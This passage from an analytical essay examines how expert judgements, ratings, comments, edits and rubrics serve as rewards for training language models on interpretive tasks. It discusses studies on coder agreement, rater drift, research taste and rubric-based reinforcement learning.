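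The results for individual dimensions are also hard to explain by tacit knowledge alone. Accuracy averaged 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% for the other three. Lin and colleagues reason that the model could judge the easier dimensions from the proposal's text, whereas the harder ones required outside knowledge or value judgements. But market size depends on facts outside the proposal, and they list it elsewhere among the dimensions that often need such knowledge. Accuracy for innovativeness was 4.1%, worse than random guessing on a five- or ten-point scale. A model that is wrong this often probably has a systematic bias, such as scoring nearly everything too high, and it could have that bias however well the experts explained their judgements.

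Tacit knowledge is still a plausible part of the explanation. A better test would be to collect the criteria before any scoring, put them in a strong model's prompt, and measure how much its scores differed from the expert's.

### Whether standards hold still

Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some of the proposals again about three months later. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores and don't establish a general rate of drift.

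When the experts rescored cases, their new scores matched their old ones exactly less often than the fine-tuned model's scores matched those of Expert B or Expert D. But the experts were much steadier than exact matching suggests, since all of their new scores were within one point of the old ones. Even after editing, the model was off by two points or more in four cases out of ten.

Some drift is harmless. If an expert starts scoring every output one point higher, the differences between outputs stay the same, and so do the advantages GRPO calculates from them. Here some scores rose while others fell, which can change the ranking. If the changes are random, averaging repeated scores will reduce their effect. But if the expert has learned something, the average mixes an old standard with a new one. A researcher who has read forty interviews may interpret the first one differently, and reflexive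 researchers would call that progress in the analysis. A developer would then have to replace the early judgements, because collecting more of them would only repeat a view the expert has given up.

### Reliability and validity

Experts who consistently agree with one another can still be wrong. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result, from validity, which is whether they measure what they are supposed to. If two coders label every remark about night shifts as a childcare problem, their labels have perfect reliability but poor validity. Marston and colleagues point out that a model can likewise reproduce a human coder's label by matching a keyword, without grasping what the speaker meant.

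In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement is a good guide to quality, using 2,560 messages from schoolteachers and other educators to an AI platform. Three human coders, all with some training in education, did three rounds of practice, settling borderline cases together, and then labelled the messages from a codebook of 72 codes. Five language models coded the same messages using definitions the human coders had written. A message could receive several codes and got about two on average.

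The researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes two coders share by the number of different codes they used between them. If one coder chooses "Unit Planning" and "Grading" and another chooses "Unit Planning" and "Tiered Scaffolding", they share one code out of three, for a score of 0.33. Pairs of human coders averaged about 0.52, while human-model pairs averaged 0.30. Most studies of this kind would conclude from these figures that the models coded worse.

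The researchers then brought in a verifier, an education researcher with a doctorate and school teaching experience who had taken no part in the coding. The verifier saw 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them, and could prefer one, accept both or reject both. In 555 pairs, one set came from a human and the other from a model. The verifier preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the human's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

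The overall split was even, but the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its contests with human coders and Gemini 3.5 Flash won 58%, while GPT-4o won 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%. Liu and colleagues also fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the verifier's preferences. Claude Opus scored 0.063 higher than the best human coder, which gives it a predicted win rate of 51.6% against that coder. The best model scored 0.875 higher than the worst, which gives it a predicted win rate of 71% against that model.

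For some individual codes, agreement was consistent with the verifier's preferences. Humans and models largely agreed on "Special Education (IEP)", and where they differed, the verifier endorsed the code 64% of the time, whether a human or a model had applied it. For "ELA Skills Development", which covers English language arts, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well (0.48), but in disputed cases the verifier endorsed the code 30% of the time when a human had applied it and 61% when a model had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the humans had learned to apply this code too narrowly, which would mean that their practice sessions had made a shared mistake more consistent.

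Low agreement was just as poor a guide. Humans and models rarely agreed on "Inquiry and Deep Questions", where the verifier endorsed 65% of the models' disputed uses and 23% of the humans'. For "Tiered Scaffolding" (adjusting support to pupils' levels), the verifier endorsed 86% of the humans' uses and only 27% of the models'. The models were weakest on codes like this one, the most interpretive type, which required coders to infer a teaching purpose that the educator had not stated.

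These code-level figures are rough, partly because half of the codes had only about 18 disputed cases or fewer. The verifier also chose between whole sets of codes, so a doubtful code could be endorsed because the others in its set were better. A verifier who preferred more codes per message would favour the stronger models, which applied more than the humans did. However, that preference would not explain why the verifier rejected so many of the models' uses of "Tiered Scaffolding".

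One verifier is enough to show that an independent expert may disapprove of coding even when agreement is high, so quality can't be inferred from agreement alone. But one verifier can't establish that the human coders were wrong, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because another expert might have sided with them. The coders had also worked out in practice what each code covered, in discussions the verifier had missed. A narrow use of "ELA Skills Development" may have been a mistake or what the team meant by the code. A panel of verifiers would show how widely other experts share the objection, though its members could also share a bias.

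### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Experts often judge quickly and can't fully explain how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying the skill of people such as fire commanders, yet they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can learn to spot an infection early because the signs are real and a blood test soon shows whether they were right. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't have those advantages. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is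 an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is correct.

Most interpretive fields do badly by this standard. A lawyer eventually learns how a court ruled, but on Dworkin's view the court may have got the law wrong. Business experts can see whether a product succeeds, though usually years later, and they rarely find out how the proposals they rejected would have done. The researcher who reads the nurse's sentence as resignation may never get a result to check that reading against.

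Interpreters do get reactions from colleagues, often quickly. Supervisors, reviewers and seminar audiences object to some readings and let others pass, and years of this can give a critic a good sense of which readings the field will accept. So experts may be good at judging whether an answer is admissible but not at choosing the best admissible one. Fish would say that acceptance by the community is all there is to learn, but anyone who thinks a whole field can misread a text will want more than the experts' shared instincts.

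This criticism only goes so far, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitions, and an interpretation can also rest on an argument. Someone who cites the abandoned transfer requests, rather than just choosing instantly between two readings, gives other people something to check, even if the field provides no feedback. Experts' reasons are worth collecting because they let others assess the judgement, even if they do little to help a model predict scores, as in the business-proposal experiment.

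### How well models match experts' choices

AI safety research has the same shortage of feedback, since much of it concerns the risks of systems that don't exist yet. Baig and colleagues therefore used the choices of experienced researchers as their standard. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The weakest model scored about 41%. With so few pairs, random guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, and only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out later, but both scored within that range.

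Extra reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Other weaknesses had little to do with taste in research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the scoring guide told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, on a subset of only 18 pairs. Models given examples of earlier judgements often looked for shortcuts, such as a particular researcher's preferred techniques. A reward model trained on a handful of experts' judgements could learn the same shortcuts.

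The experts' choices may be a weak standard. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals before discussion, or about six minutes per proposal. Low agreement with them therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has poor judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on taste in experimental research, where researchers can often wait for the results to find out whose judgement was better, which isn't possible with the nurse's interview.

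### Whether the feedback comes from the expert

All of this assumes that the experts made the judgements themselves. Companies now buy such work on a large scale from many professions, including journalism, as the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their work for using AI to do it. One admitted this and shared an apparent termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts forbid the use of language models, and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

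Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In a large dataset, a few people doing this would shrink the estimated reward gaps between outputs without reversing them. Suppose honest judges would prefer output A to output B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If one judge in five always picks the worse output, A's share falls to about 70% and the estimated gap to about 0.87. A still has the higher estimated reward, and the developer could detect the problem from unusually low agreement among the judges.

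AI-written feedback is harder to catch by checking for agreement, because it can raise agreement. In the study of educators' messages, pairs of models had similarity scores between 0.37 and 0.68, while model-human pairs averaged 0.30. If many contractors consulted similar chatbots, their answers would tend to match, and a quality check based on agreement would favour them over an expert who had read the material and reached an unusual conclusion. The reward model would then learn from chatbot judgements labelled as expert feedback.

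Cox's evidence comes from internal documents and four anonymous contractors, so it can't show how common the practice is. According to the documents, reviewers should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs are of some use for checking a written comment, but when a contractor only chooses between two answers, there is no wording to examine, and reviewers have little besides the contractor's speed to judge whether anyone read them.

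## The forms expert feedback can take

When an expert only chooses between two answers, the developer doesn't learn why, how close the choice was, or whether the rejected answer was also acceptable. Developers can also ask the expert to rate each answer on one or more scales, comment on it, or edit it. Experts can also write general criteria for a judge model to apply to outputs the experts never see.

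### One opinion in several forms

An expert who has read the whole interview with the nurse might lean towards Reading A, resignation. This expert accepts that a colleague could defend Reading C, adaptation, but rejects the reading that the nurse loves nights. The table shows how each form of feedback would record this opinion.

| Form | What the expert records | Does the acceptance of C survive? |
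|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A is better than C | No |
| Rating on one scale | A gets 8 out of 10, C gets 7, the love of nights gets 2 | Only if the scale defines which scores are acceptable |
| Ratings on several scales | A: evidence 5, defensible 5. C: evidence 4, defensible 5 | Yes, because one scale asks about it |
| Comment | "I'd go with resignation, since the nurse asked for a transfer twice, but adaptation is a fair reading too" | Yes |
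| Edit that improves a draft of C | The draft still argues for C, with the blackout blinds added as evidence | Yes, but the preference for A is lost |
| Edit that turns a draft of C into A | The draft now argues for A | No |

Someone who thought C was indefensible would make the same pairwise choice as this expert. More choices help only partly. If the expert also prefers C to the love of nights, the Bradley-Terry model can rank the three readings, but its scale doesn't mark where acceptable readings end. A developer could fix this with little extra effort by also asking which of the answers a competent colleague could defend.

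Training can still discourage a reading that the expert rated as acceptable. Suppose the ratings serve directly as rewards, and GRPO samples two outputs arguing for A and two arguing for C. If A gets an 8, the update makes C less probable to the same extent whether the expert gave it a 7 or a 2. If the group instead contains one output each for A, C and the third reading, rated 8, 7 and 2, their advantages are 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40, and C becomes more probable. Whether training encourages an accepted reading therefore depends on the other outputs in the group.

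### Choices without reasons

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and an unreliable choice carries much less. If one proposal in each pair really was better, the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study would have picked it about 62% of the time. A choice with that reliability carries about 0.04 bits, so a developer would need at least 24 of them to learn as much as from one perfectly reliable choice.

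Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had professional screenwriters choose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate them. They then trained a generative reward model to analyse both stories in a pair and choose one. On 500 new pairs, its choices matched the screenwriters' 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size.

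Gemini, not the screenwriters, wrote the explanations that seem to have helped here. Li and colleagues kept an explanation only if Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter whichever order the pair was shown in. About 1,400 pairs met this condition, so the reward model saw no explanations for choices on which Gemini and the screenwriters differed, which may be where the screenwriters' expertise mattered most. The researchers used the remaining pairs later, in reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reaching the right verdict. Gemini agreed with the screenwriters on 60% of the test pairs without any of this training. Much of the advantage over the Bradley-Terry model may therefore come from analysing the stories before choosing, regardless of whose reasons the model learned from.

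GRPO needs a score for each output, but this reward model compares two outputs. Li and colleagues picked one output in each group at random as a reference, and gave each of the others +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't. In an interpretive task, if the reference was a good argument for Reading A, a sound version of Reading C could get −1, the same score as the love of nights. The method worked reasonably well for stories. With the rest of the training kept the same, people preferred its stories 62.7% of the time over those from a policy trained with the Bradley-Terry reward.

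### Ratings on several scales

An expert can rate a single output without comparing it with another. Developers usually turn ratings into a reward by training a model to predict them, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the expert rates an interpretation 7 and the model predicts 4, the penalty is 9. Rating an answer on several scales can separate its strengths from its weaknesses, but each scale adds a question for the expert to answer.

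*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used ratings on three scales to train models that advise writers. Such advice is partly interpretive, since good editors can disagree about a story's biggest problem.

The ratings came from Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*. They made three damaged versions of each of 326 very short stories, by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight language models wrote feedback on the stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The raters judged whether the advice would fix the story's biggest problem, whether it was specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. Stahl and colleagues call these qualities priority, specificity and actionability.

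The raters wrote their own feedback on each story before they saw the model's, which encouraged them to read carefully. Rashkin and colleagues don't describe them as experts in writing or editing, so their ratings are best treated as ordinary human feedback rather than expert feedback. The task was also easier to check than most interpretation, because the researchers had put a fault in each damaged story.

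Stahl and colleagues trained one reward model per scale and measured the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.54 for priority, 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity. The raters' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, followed the same order, at 0.33, 0.40 and 0.61. People can easily see whether a comment mentions anything in the story, but they often disagree about what is most wrong with the story, and a reward model can't learn a shared standard if the raters don't have one.

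The overall reward was the average of the three predictions:

reward = (priority + specificity + actionability) / 3

When the reward is the average of three scores, feedback that scores 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6 gets the same reward, 0.7, as feedback that scores 0.7 on all three. The first might be very precise about a minor problem. The raters recorded this difference, but averaging removes it from the reward used to train the policy.

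The researchers then trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with a variant of GRPO. They used 908 training stories from each of three collections and sampled eight pieces of feedback per story. Three passes through 908 stories produce about 21,800 outputs to score, more than eleven times the number that people had rated.

Training raised the reward for every model. With a prompt that simply asked for a list of feedback, the average reward for Google's Gemma 2 9B on the first collection rose from 0.81 to 0.95. Because training aimed to raise these scores, Stahl and colleagues also had three larger language models compare the feedback in pairs to rank the systems. Gemma's average rank barely improved on the first collection, from 4.93 to 4.76, where lower is better. On longer stories from Reddit, it improved from 4.28 to 2.96, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.11. But Llama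 3.1 8B, given the same prompt, ranked worse on all three collections after training, by margins ranging from slight to clear, despite its higher reward.

The researchers also trained versions of Gemma, each on a single scale. The version trained only on actionability ranked best on every collection. The one trained only on priority reached a priority score of 0.97 on the first collection, but the judges ranked it below the untrained model on both that collection and the Reddit stories.

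Finally, five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing each rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. The researchers hired them through the freelance site Upwork at $15 an hour. The table gives their average ratings. Constructiveness is a judgement of overall quality.

| System | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
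| Gemma, averaged reward | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

The averaged reward raised constructiveness by 0.14, while rewarding actionability alone raised it by 0.46. The averaged reward left human ratings of priority almost unchanged, though the priority reward model scored the trained Gemma much higher than the untrained one on the first collection (0.93 against 0.67). The policy seems to have learned to produce priorities that the reward model scored highly but the human raters didn't see as an improvement.

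Stahl and colleagues conclude that actionability is the main driver of constructive feedback, but their definition of it changed during the study. The original raters judged whether following the advice would improve the story. Under the guidelines for the final five, raters judged whether the feedback gave the author a clear path to improving it. A concrete but misguided suggestion could rate well under the later definition, though not the original one.

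The final raters have a better claim to expertise than the original ones, but "experience in writing or editing" covers a wide range, and their agreement was modest, at 0.31. The experiment is good evidence that training a model on ratings from people without special knowledge can make its advice more useful. It doesn't test whether experts' ratings would have improved the advice more.

### Learning from writers' edits

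An edit shows what the expert would have written, which is useful when every available answer is poor. It also keeps the parts of the draft the expert was willing to leave alone.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built a reward model from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited. The paragraphs were 150 to 400 words long and received about eight edits each on average. The researchers paired each original with its fully edited version and treated the edited one as better. The data also included scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing, so one edited paragraph could provide both a preference and two ratings.

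They trained the reward model on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets, where its accuracy averaged 74.3%. A model trained only on the scores reached 73.4%, and one trained only on the comparisons reached 67.7%. In this experiment, the scores were more useful for training than knowing which version came second, and combining the two helped only slightly.

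The 74.3% average is inflated by one of the five datasets, which pairs human writing with AI writing. The reward model got 99.8% of those pairs right, but Pangram, a commercial AI detector that does not judge quality, got 100%. Without that dataset, the reward model's average falls to 67.9%. It was right about 67% of the time when both texts came from people, which is a better test of literary judgement. On a large set of choices by members of the public, it was right 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, though the public may have been judging something other than writing quality.

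Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether the reward responded to individual edits by undoing all the edits in each test paragraph and restoring them one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model's training paragraphs had either all of their edits or none. This suggests that a reward trained on whole edited paragraphs can still detect small improvements.

They then used the reward model to choose between outputs. A language model wrote a draft and 20 edited versions of it, and they chose the edit that the reward model scored highest. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading American creative writing programmes, ranked the draft, the chosen edit and a random edit that scored no lower than the draft. The chosen edit had the best average rank, at 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers preferred the higher-scoring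 version 66% of the time. An individual writer did so only 55% of the time when two scores were at most half a point apart, but 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points.

These are encouraging results from people who do count as experts. But the researchers used the reward only to select finished outputs, not to train the writing model. Reinforcement learning would push the policy much harder towards whatever the reward model overvalues. GRPO would also magnify small score differences, where the writers agreed least with the reward model.

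A reward model trained on edits also learns mostly about texts that resemble the drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues recognised that their model, trained only on edited AI writing, might not score excellent human prose correctly. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, assigning each a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, assigning each 7.5. Interpretive tasks have a similar problem. An expert correcting a draft of Reading C will often improve its evidence and wording without replacing it with Reading A, because starting again takes longer. A developer who wants to know which interpretation the expert prefers would have to ask separately.

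Cost is harder to compare. The nine writers received $100 for ranking ten sets of three paragraphs, or $10 a set. Editing a paragraph in eight places would normally take longer than ranking three, but each edit can also serve as a demonstration. The researchers used the same edits to train the language models that wrote the 20 versions, teaching them to find and rewrite weak phrases.

### Turning comments into rewards

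A written comment can record the expert's full opinion of Readings A and C, including the reasons. It can also suggest a reading that the model never proposed, which choosing between or rating the model's outputs can't do. But converting the comment into a numerical reward can lose information that the expert included.

One solution is to have a language model translate comments into labels. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tried this with 26 people who watched an agent move across a grid and knew the correct path, which the agent didn't. They could write, for example, that the first two steps were right and the agent should then go above the clock. GPT-4o turned such comments into positive or negative labels for individual squares, which the agent used to update its reward.

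The agent found the entire path in 25.5% of trials after four comments, and never after four pairwise choices. But comments also had no success until the researchers told participants how to write them. Participants had been writing comments like "follow the gray path", even though the agent couldn't see the path. With instructions, 70.6% of the labels derived from comments were correct, compared with 63.7% of those derived from pairwise choices. Experts who comment on interpretations might need similar guidance, because a comment like "This misses the tone" is of little use to a judge model unless the expert also identifies the sentence.

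The developer can also train on a comment's effect instead of translating the comment. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a small Llama model attempts a task, receives a written critique, and tries again. One method trains the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt, without seeing the critique. Another trains it to predict the critique. On a story-writing benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the two methods reached 8.80 and 8.40, while GRPO with scores alone reached 6.83. On logic puzzles, they solved 80% and 88%, compared with 37% for GRPO. The gains in competition mathematics were much smaller.

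These critiques were written by a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, not by experts. The model in training had 8 billion, so some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's greater ability. On puzzles and mathematics, Song and colleagues found that the critiques usually helped more than being told only "correct" or "incorrect". They didn't make this comparison for creative writing, so those results don't show how much of the improvement came from what the comments said.

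For the night-shift remark, the result would depend on how the model revised its answer. If the expert commented that resignation is the better reading but adaptation is fair, the model might drop adaptation altogether. Training it to produce that revision would lose the expert's acceptance of C, even though the comment stated it plainly.

### More per item or more per hour

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six forms of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of flawed behaviour, descriptions that assign a value to a type of situation, and comparisons between two such descriptions. They trained a reward model to predict the numbers given in ratings and descriptions. They converted the other forms into pairs, treating a correction as preferred to the original behaviour and a demonstration as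 preferred to random behaviour.

Across ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving, other forms of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, and the two based on descriptions generally did best. Descriptions were also more robust to errors that the researchers added to the feedback. These results are evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are the best form to collect. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted the trained agent's performance, which is a reason to be cautious about correlations like those in the story experiment.

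However, a program generated all of this feedback from a known reward, which interpretive tasks lack, and the corrections came from agents that had already mastered the tasks. The study also compared 10,000 items of each form, which doesn't account for the extra effort a correction takes compared with a choice. The grid experiment used real people, but it also compared equal numbers of comments and choices. Both studies suggest that a richer item can teach more, but they don't show whether richer items are a better use of an expert's time.

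Whether to ask experts for more than a bare choice depends largely on how long they need to read before judging. Christiano and colleagues collected 900 choices between video clips in under an hour, or about one every four seconds. A 30-second comment on each would have cut the number to about 106 an hour. But if an expert needs half an hour to read an interview and two interpretations of it, and another three minutes to write a comment, ten hours would yield 20 choices without comments or 18 with them. In long interpretive tasks, experts spend most of their time reading, so asking for reasons and a list of the acceptable answers adds relatively little time.

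## Written criteria as a reward

A written criterion can apply to every interpretation the model produces, including those no expert will read, whereas a comment directly addresses only one. The expert writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into a reward.

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

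### From marks to a score

Suppose an expert writes four yes-or-no criteria for interpretations of the nurse's remark, "I don't mind the night shifts any more." Three describe strengths. The fourth describes a fault and has a negative weight, so an interpretation that has the fault loses points.

The model then argues for Reading A, resignation. It quotes the nurse's account of the two transfer requests and explains that it is doing a thematic analysis. It ignores the nurse's liking for the quiet ward, which counts against resignation. It also claims that the nurse stopped asking out of fear of the manager, though nothing in the interview supports this.

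| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes its evidence | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Answers the passage against it | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Names its approach | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Asserts a motive without evidence | −2 | Committed | −2 |

The output earns 3 points. The highest possible total is 8, for an output with all three strengths and no fault, and the lowest is −2. The formula places the output's total on a scale from 0 to 1:

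score = (points − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

score = (3 − (−2)) / (8 − (−2)) = 5 / 10 = 0.5

A developer can get the same result by rewording the fault as a strength, "avoids asserting a motive without evidence", with a weight of +2. The output then earns 5 points out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach. Dividing the original 3 points by the positive weights alone would give 0.375, but training with GRPO would be unaffected. All outputs for a prompt face the same rubric, so changing the scale shifts and stretches all their scores equally, and the advantage calculation cancels the change.

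The relative sizes of the weights matter. Removing the invented motive would raise the score to 0.7, while answering the contrary passage would raise it to 0.8. An expert who thinks inventing a motive is worse than overlooking a passage has therefore chosen the wrong weights.

The wording of a criterion about a fault also has to match the sign of its weight. In one example published by Gunjal and colleagues, an answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. Another describes the fault itself, which is failing to mention the risk of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. If both weights have the same sign, a judge model that takes the wording literally will score one of the criteria backwards.

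### Why partial credit helps

GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all get the same reward, and an all-or-nothing reward makes such groups common. Suppose the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, and the training program samples G outputs independently. The chance that they all succeed is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance that every output gets the same reward is

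p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bansal and colleagues get 43% by setting p to 0.1 and G to 8. The first term is then negligible and the second is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If the policy succeeds on a prompt one time in a hundred, the figure is 92%. Sampling 64 outputs instead of 8 would cut the 43% to about 0.1%, but would take eight times the compute.

Easy prompts cause the same problem. If 95% of a model's readings of an interview are admissible, every reading passes in 66% of groups of eight, and a reward that checks only admissibility provides no signal in those groups. Easy prompts also seem to have been more common than hard ones in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Under their pass-or-fail reward, about 93.5% of groups had uniform scores, but only about 18% of groups failed entirely. If the two figures come from comparable samples, every output succeeded in about three-quarters of groups.

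A rubric can distinguish between outputs that a pass/fail reward would score the same. To build one for rewriting search queries, Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewrites, chosen to include both successes and failures. The experts gave each rewrite an outcome score of 0, 1 or 2 and explained why. Their explanations became four criteria: whether the rewrite kept the question's intent (weight 0.35), kept its key names and numbers (0.25), made it more specific (0.25) and was well formed (0.15). A judge model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before any training, the researchers compared the judge's totals with held-back expert labels to check that it ranked strong rewrites above weak ones. Other developers could easily copy this step, since collecting a hundred judgements takes little effort compared with training on a faulty reward.

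The experts' criteria improved both what the model learned and how often it learned. A reward built only from graded retrieval measures gave differing scores in 41.4% of groups, nearly as many as with the rubric. But the model trained with this reward found a passage containing the answer among its top three results for 71.9% of questions, the same as searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised this to about 74%.

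However, this task was partly checkable. The researchers had finance in mind but ran the experiment on public general-knowledge questions, where a program could search the retrieved passages for a known answer. These checks made up 55% to 85% of the reward, and the researchers also used them afterwards to see whether the rubric had helped. Interpretations of the nurse's remark could not be checked in an equivalent way.

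### Rubric training in medicine and writing

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested rubric rewards on about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a separate rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then produced 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

The researchers combined the criteria in two ways. In the explicit method, the judge marked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In the implicit method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The implicit method did better overall. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, it brought relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria,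 such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues could therefore compare criteria written by experts with criteria written by a model. They trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
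|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The clinicians' criteria did about as well as the best model-written ones, with a one-point gap that could easily be chance. The model wrote worse criteria when it had no reference answer. Experts may therefore contribute as much by supplying a good answer as by writing criteria. In interpretation, though, a reference answer usually supports one reading. Criteria derived from an essay on the nurse's resignation would probably require answers to mention the two transfer requests, which might matter less in a sound argument for adaptation.

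A model trained on rubrics also has an advantage on a test scored with rubrics, especially since GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but doesn't have this weakness.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, applied the method to writing and emotional intelligence. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or the two together, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 examples. Under one rubric, for a plain narrative style, the writing should show quiet acceptance of fate, concrete physical detail and restrained emotion, and any hint of artificiality counts as a significant failure.

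The model's average score on seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5. It gained about four points on each of two writing tests and six on a test of emotional intelligence. The largest gain, 13 points, came on a test of how well models judge writing, and without that test the average gain would be 3.9 points. Huang and colleagues describe their tests as centred on the humanities, but none is designed to test whether a model can defend one reading of a text against another. The writing tests also use language models as judges, so a higher score may not mean that experienced writers would like the model's writing more.

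### Criteria for legal work

Legal questions are closer to interpretation. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale AI, includes 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria written by people with law degrees. It is a test rather than a training experiment, but its criteria have the same form as those used for rewards.

Weights run from −10 to 10. A criterion weighted 8 or more is essential to an adequate answer, and one weighted 1 to 3 is an optional improvement. One negative criterion deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Each criterion has to cover one thing, avoid repeating another criterion, and contain all the information the judge needs. It also has to be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it.

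The requirement that criteria be objective causes problems in interpretive tasks. In an example from Dworkin, a statute invalidates "sacrilegious" contracts, and a contract has been signed on a Sunday. The criterion "concludes that the contract is invalid" is objective, but it penalises a defensible answer that the contract is valid. "Argues persuasively" avoids this, but readers will disagree about which answers meet it. The best criteria often check for specific content, such as a note that the statute leaves "sacrilegious" undefined or an argument against the answer's own conclusion. PRBench's category for handling uncertainty could include such criteria.

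The experts agreed more about which criteria to use than about whether answers met them. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria across law and finance as valid. But when two experts marked models' answers to the same 101 tasks, their agreement was only 0.589 (kappa). Two of the three judge models tested agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.60.

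Scale AI, which sells this kind of training, describes on its website using rubric rewards for legal reasoning. In a sample case from West Virginia, one criterion is that the answer explains that the "true object" of a service was counting inventory, not processing data. A court had already settled this point, so the criterion tests whether a model can reconstruct a known ruling. This is easier to mark than an argument about an undecided case.

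### Whether quality divides into criteria

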